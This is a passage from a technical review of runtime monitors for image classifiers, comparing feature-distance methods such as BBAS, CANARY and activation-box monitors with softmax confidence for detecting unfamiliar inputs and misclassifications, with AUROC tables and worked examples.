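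Hashemi and colleagues wanted the monitor to raise alarms only for pictures the network misclassifies. They set it to accept 90% of correctly classified familiar pictures and raise alarms on the other 10%. Random alarms at that rate would catch 10% of errors. The table shows the share of errors caught for a CIFAR-10 network.

| Misclassified pictures | No clusters | Three clusters per class |
|---|---|---|
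| CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise | 3.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| Textures | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| Traffic signs | 19.0% | 39.0% |

Without clusters, the monitor did worse than random alarms in four of these five groups. Clustering improved all five, but the monitor still missed most of the errors. It did better for a traffic-sign network, where it caught 50% of errors on traffic signs and 75% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Hashemi and colleagues compared the monitor with other feature monitors but not with confidence, so these results do not show whether an engineer should prefer it to confidence.

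*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* introduces BBAS, which replaces the yes-or-no answer with a count of the monitored values that fall outside the nearest box of the predicted class. For convolutional layers, these values are each filter's lowest and highest response and the share of positions where the filter is active. BBAS also monitors the features from the penultimate layer.

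A second version averages the counts over all classes, using the softmax probabilities as weights:

score = Σ p(k) · (number of values outside the nearest box of class k).

Suppose a picture has 3 values outside the nearest cat box and 30 outside the nearest dog box. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, the score is 3.3. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 13.8, even though the picture fits the cat box equally well. The table shows AUROCs for near and far unfamiliar collections.

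| Training data and network | Group | Confidence | BBAS, predicted class | BBAS, softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | far | 77.76% | 88.03% | 88.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | near | 80.27% | 77.45% | 79.96% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | far | 85.23% | 91.83% | 95.11% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | near | 76.02% | 75.54% | 78.60% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | far | 86.04% | 90.46% | 92.02% |
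| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | near | 73.52% | 81.97% | 82.33% |

For the two ResNets, the boxes of the predicted class did better than confidence on far collections but slightly worse on near ones. Softmax weights improved the result in every row, by about 3 points for ResNet-50, so the classifier's probabilities contain some information that the boxes lack. The gain need not come from low confidence, though, because comparing a picture with the boxes of several plausible classes might help even if the classes had equal weight.

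The improvement also depends on the threshold. For ResNet-50, the weighted score reduced FPR@95 on far collections to 22.4%, compared with 51.5% for confidence. On near collections, its FPR@95 was 66.2%, no better than the 65.7% for confidence.

### Directions that confidence ignores

Checking features can provide information that confidence doesn't, because features can change a great deal without affecting confidence. Suppose a classifier's cat logit equals one feature and its dog logit equals the other. Two pictures with features (2, 0) and (12, 10) both have a logit gap of 2 and a confidence of 0.88, but they are 14 units apart. If all the training cats lie near (2, 0), a distance check can flag the second picture, while a confidence monitor gives both pictures the same score.

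*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the general case. When the features change slightly, confidence changes in proportion to how far they move along one direction, the gradient of confidence. A small move at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect, meaning that any effect shrinks faster than the move. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so small moves in 767 independent directions have no first-order effect on its confidence.

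The statement holds only for small changes to one picture, because the gradient has a different direction for other pictures and a large move along an ignored direction can change confidence. The same statement is true of any smooth single-number score, including a distance. The figure of 767 therefore shows that another score might add information, but not that distance is better than confidence or that it adds anything useful in practice.

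In some networks, the features can move any distance in certain directions without changing the output. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 penultimate features but only 1,000 logits. At least 1,048 independent directions therefore leave all the logits unchanged. Another direction raises all the logits equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

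Zöngür and colleagues also include directions that the final layer responds to only slightly. They sort directions by the strength of this response and split the list so that the training features have about the same average length in both parts. They then use only the weak part to measure how similar a new picture is to training pictures. This separated far collections from familiar pictures better than the full features did. For near collections, methods that clip or rescale activations worked better on the strong part.

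They suggest that training changes the weak directions little because these directions have almost no effect on the training score. The features then keep information that has little to do with the trained classes but can show that a picture is very different from the training pictures. This would explain the result from Yang and colleagues' colon-tissue network, whose features identified unrelated pictures better than its confidence did.

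### Combining distance with confidence

Shin and Kim built CANARY to use the ignored directions. It works on an already trained classifier. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most, which leaves 256 in ViT-B/16. It then measures the distance from the new picture to the 100th nearest training picture of the predicted class.

Distance and confidence have different scales, so CANARY compares each with its values on correctly classified validation pictures. Let c be the share of these pictures whose confidence is no higher than the new picture's, and let t be the share that lie further from their training data. The combined score is

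w · ln c + (1 − w) · ln t,

where a higher score means that the label is more likely to be right. Shin and Kim choose the weight w on ordinary validation pictures, and it ranges from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the network.

With w = 0.9, a picture with c = 0.6 and t = 0.01 scores −0.92, and one with c = 0.4 and t = 0.5 scores −0.89. The classifier is more confident about the first picture, but CANARY ranks it lower because it is unusually far from the training pictures of its predicted class.

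Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 kinds of shifted pictures, such as blurred photographs and artistic renditions. They measured how many more errors a monitor accepts than one with a perfect ranking, averaged over thresholds. On this measure, CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and shift. On AUROC, it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

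Most of the gains were small, however. Averaged over the 77 shifts, the AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4. CANARY helped most in networks whose confidence was worst at ranking their answers.

These tests measure failure prediction. The pictures still belonged to ImageNet classes, so the 382 successes do not show that CANARY detects unknown objects. By design, it also misses errors whose features are typical of the wrong class.

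Distance alone was a poor guide to errors. A score based on distance to the nearest training pictures of any class had an AUROC of 0.494 for ViT-B/16 and 0.525 for ConvNeXt-B, close to guessing, while confidence had an AUROC of about 0.85 for both. An engineer who wants to catch errors on shifted pictures of known classes should keep the confidence monitor and use distance as a small correction.

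### Stability under small changes

A monitor can also supplement confidence by altering the picture slightly and checking whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use small rotations, brightness or contrast changes, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is high if the label stays the same and the confidence changes little.

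On unaltered pictures, this score was worse than confidence at finding errors in every family of networks tested. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Kalita and Singh's proof helps explain why. It shows that an alteration can change the label only if the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. With a margin of 6, for example, the logits must move by at least 4.24. Stability therefore depends on the margin, which can be calculated from the original output, and on how far the logits move. Among unaltered pictures with similar margins, how far the logits moved predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

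Consistency helped where confidence was misleading. It found errors better than the margin on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. It also separated ordinary pictures from ones an attacker had altered by at most 2/255 per pixel, with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37 because attacked pictures tended to have higher confidence than the originals. The gain on noisy pictures did not extend to kinds of shift that Kalita and Singh had not used for fitting. An attacker who also aims for stability can evade the check, but such attacks succeed much less often.

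### Harmless changes and the choice of distance

A distance monitor may reject correct answers, because a picture can be far from the training data and still be easy to classify. Many of the brightened pictures that Guérin and colleagues used are examples.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) reduces false alarms by storing the patterns seen in training along with every pattern that could result if the values in an earlier layer changed by up to a chosen amount. The monitor then cannot raise an alarm for any change within that limit. Fog or a new camera may cause larger changes, but raising the limit also makes the monitor accept more unfamiliar pictures.

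Using more layers also helps BBAS detect far collections but makes it worse at detecting near ones. In the CIFAR-100 network, BBAS had an AUROC of 83.5% on far collections and 79.6% on near ones when it used only the penultimate features. Adding the last three convolutional layers of each block raised the far result to 90.0% but lowered the near one to 77.1%. Earlier layers respond to simple textures and colours, which differ from the training data in far collections but not much in near ones.

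Different distance measures can give very different results in the same network. When an ImageNet ResNet-50 was tested on image collections similar to its training data, one standard distance to the class averages had an AUROC of 55.4%, and a variant had 77.0%. The distance to the nearest training pictures had an AUROC of 71.1%. Confidence had 76.0%, which was better than two of the three distance measures.

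Some distances are designed to ignore overall size. BBAS divides most of its values by their combined length, which helps on many photographs. But in a ReLU network without bias terms, this gives a picture and a copy made a thousand times brighter the same values, so BBAS's boxes cannot distinguish them, while the older monitor's boxes can. No distance between penultimate features can solve the problem of feature overlap.

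### Confidence on pictures already flagged

The most direct way to find out how useful confidence is away from the training data is to measure it only on pictures that a distance monitor has flagged. A literature search found no study that does this.

An AUROC over all pictures cannot replace this test. Suppose a distance monitor flags every unknown picture and 10% of familiar ones. The classifier's confidence is 0.99 on every accepted picture and spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 on the flagged ones, whether familiar or unknown. Confidence then has an AUROC of 0.95 over all pictures but only 0.5 among the flagged ones, so it would add no information to the distance monitor's flag.

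Henzinger and colleagues tried the opposite, applying a confidence threshold to the pictures their boxes had accepted, but found no combination that was clearly better. They suggest this is because a confidence threshold is itself a kind of box around the network's output. The results for BBAS with softmax weights and for CANARY show that confidence and distance contain different information, but these results are averaged over flagged and accepted pictures, so the benefit of combining the two could come entirely from pictures near the training data.

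A proper test would measure, among the flagged pictures, how well confidence separates familiar classes from unknown ones and how well it separates correct labels from wrong ones, since it might do well at one and fail at the other. The test would also need to use several distance measures and flagging thresholds, because each selects different pictures. A monitor that flags 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would provide 2,500 pictures of familiar classes, enough for a fairly precise AUROC. Researchers who already have confidence and distance scores for each picture in a benchmark could run this test without training anything new.
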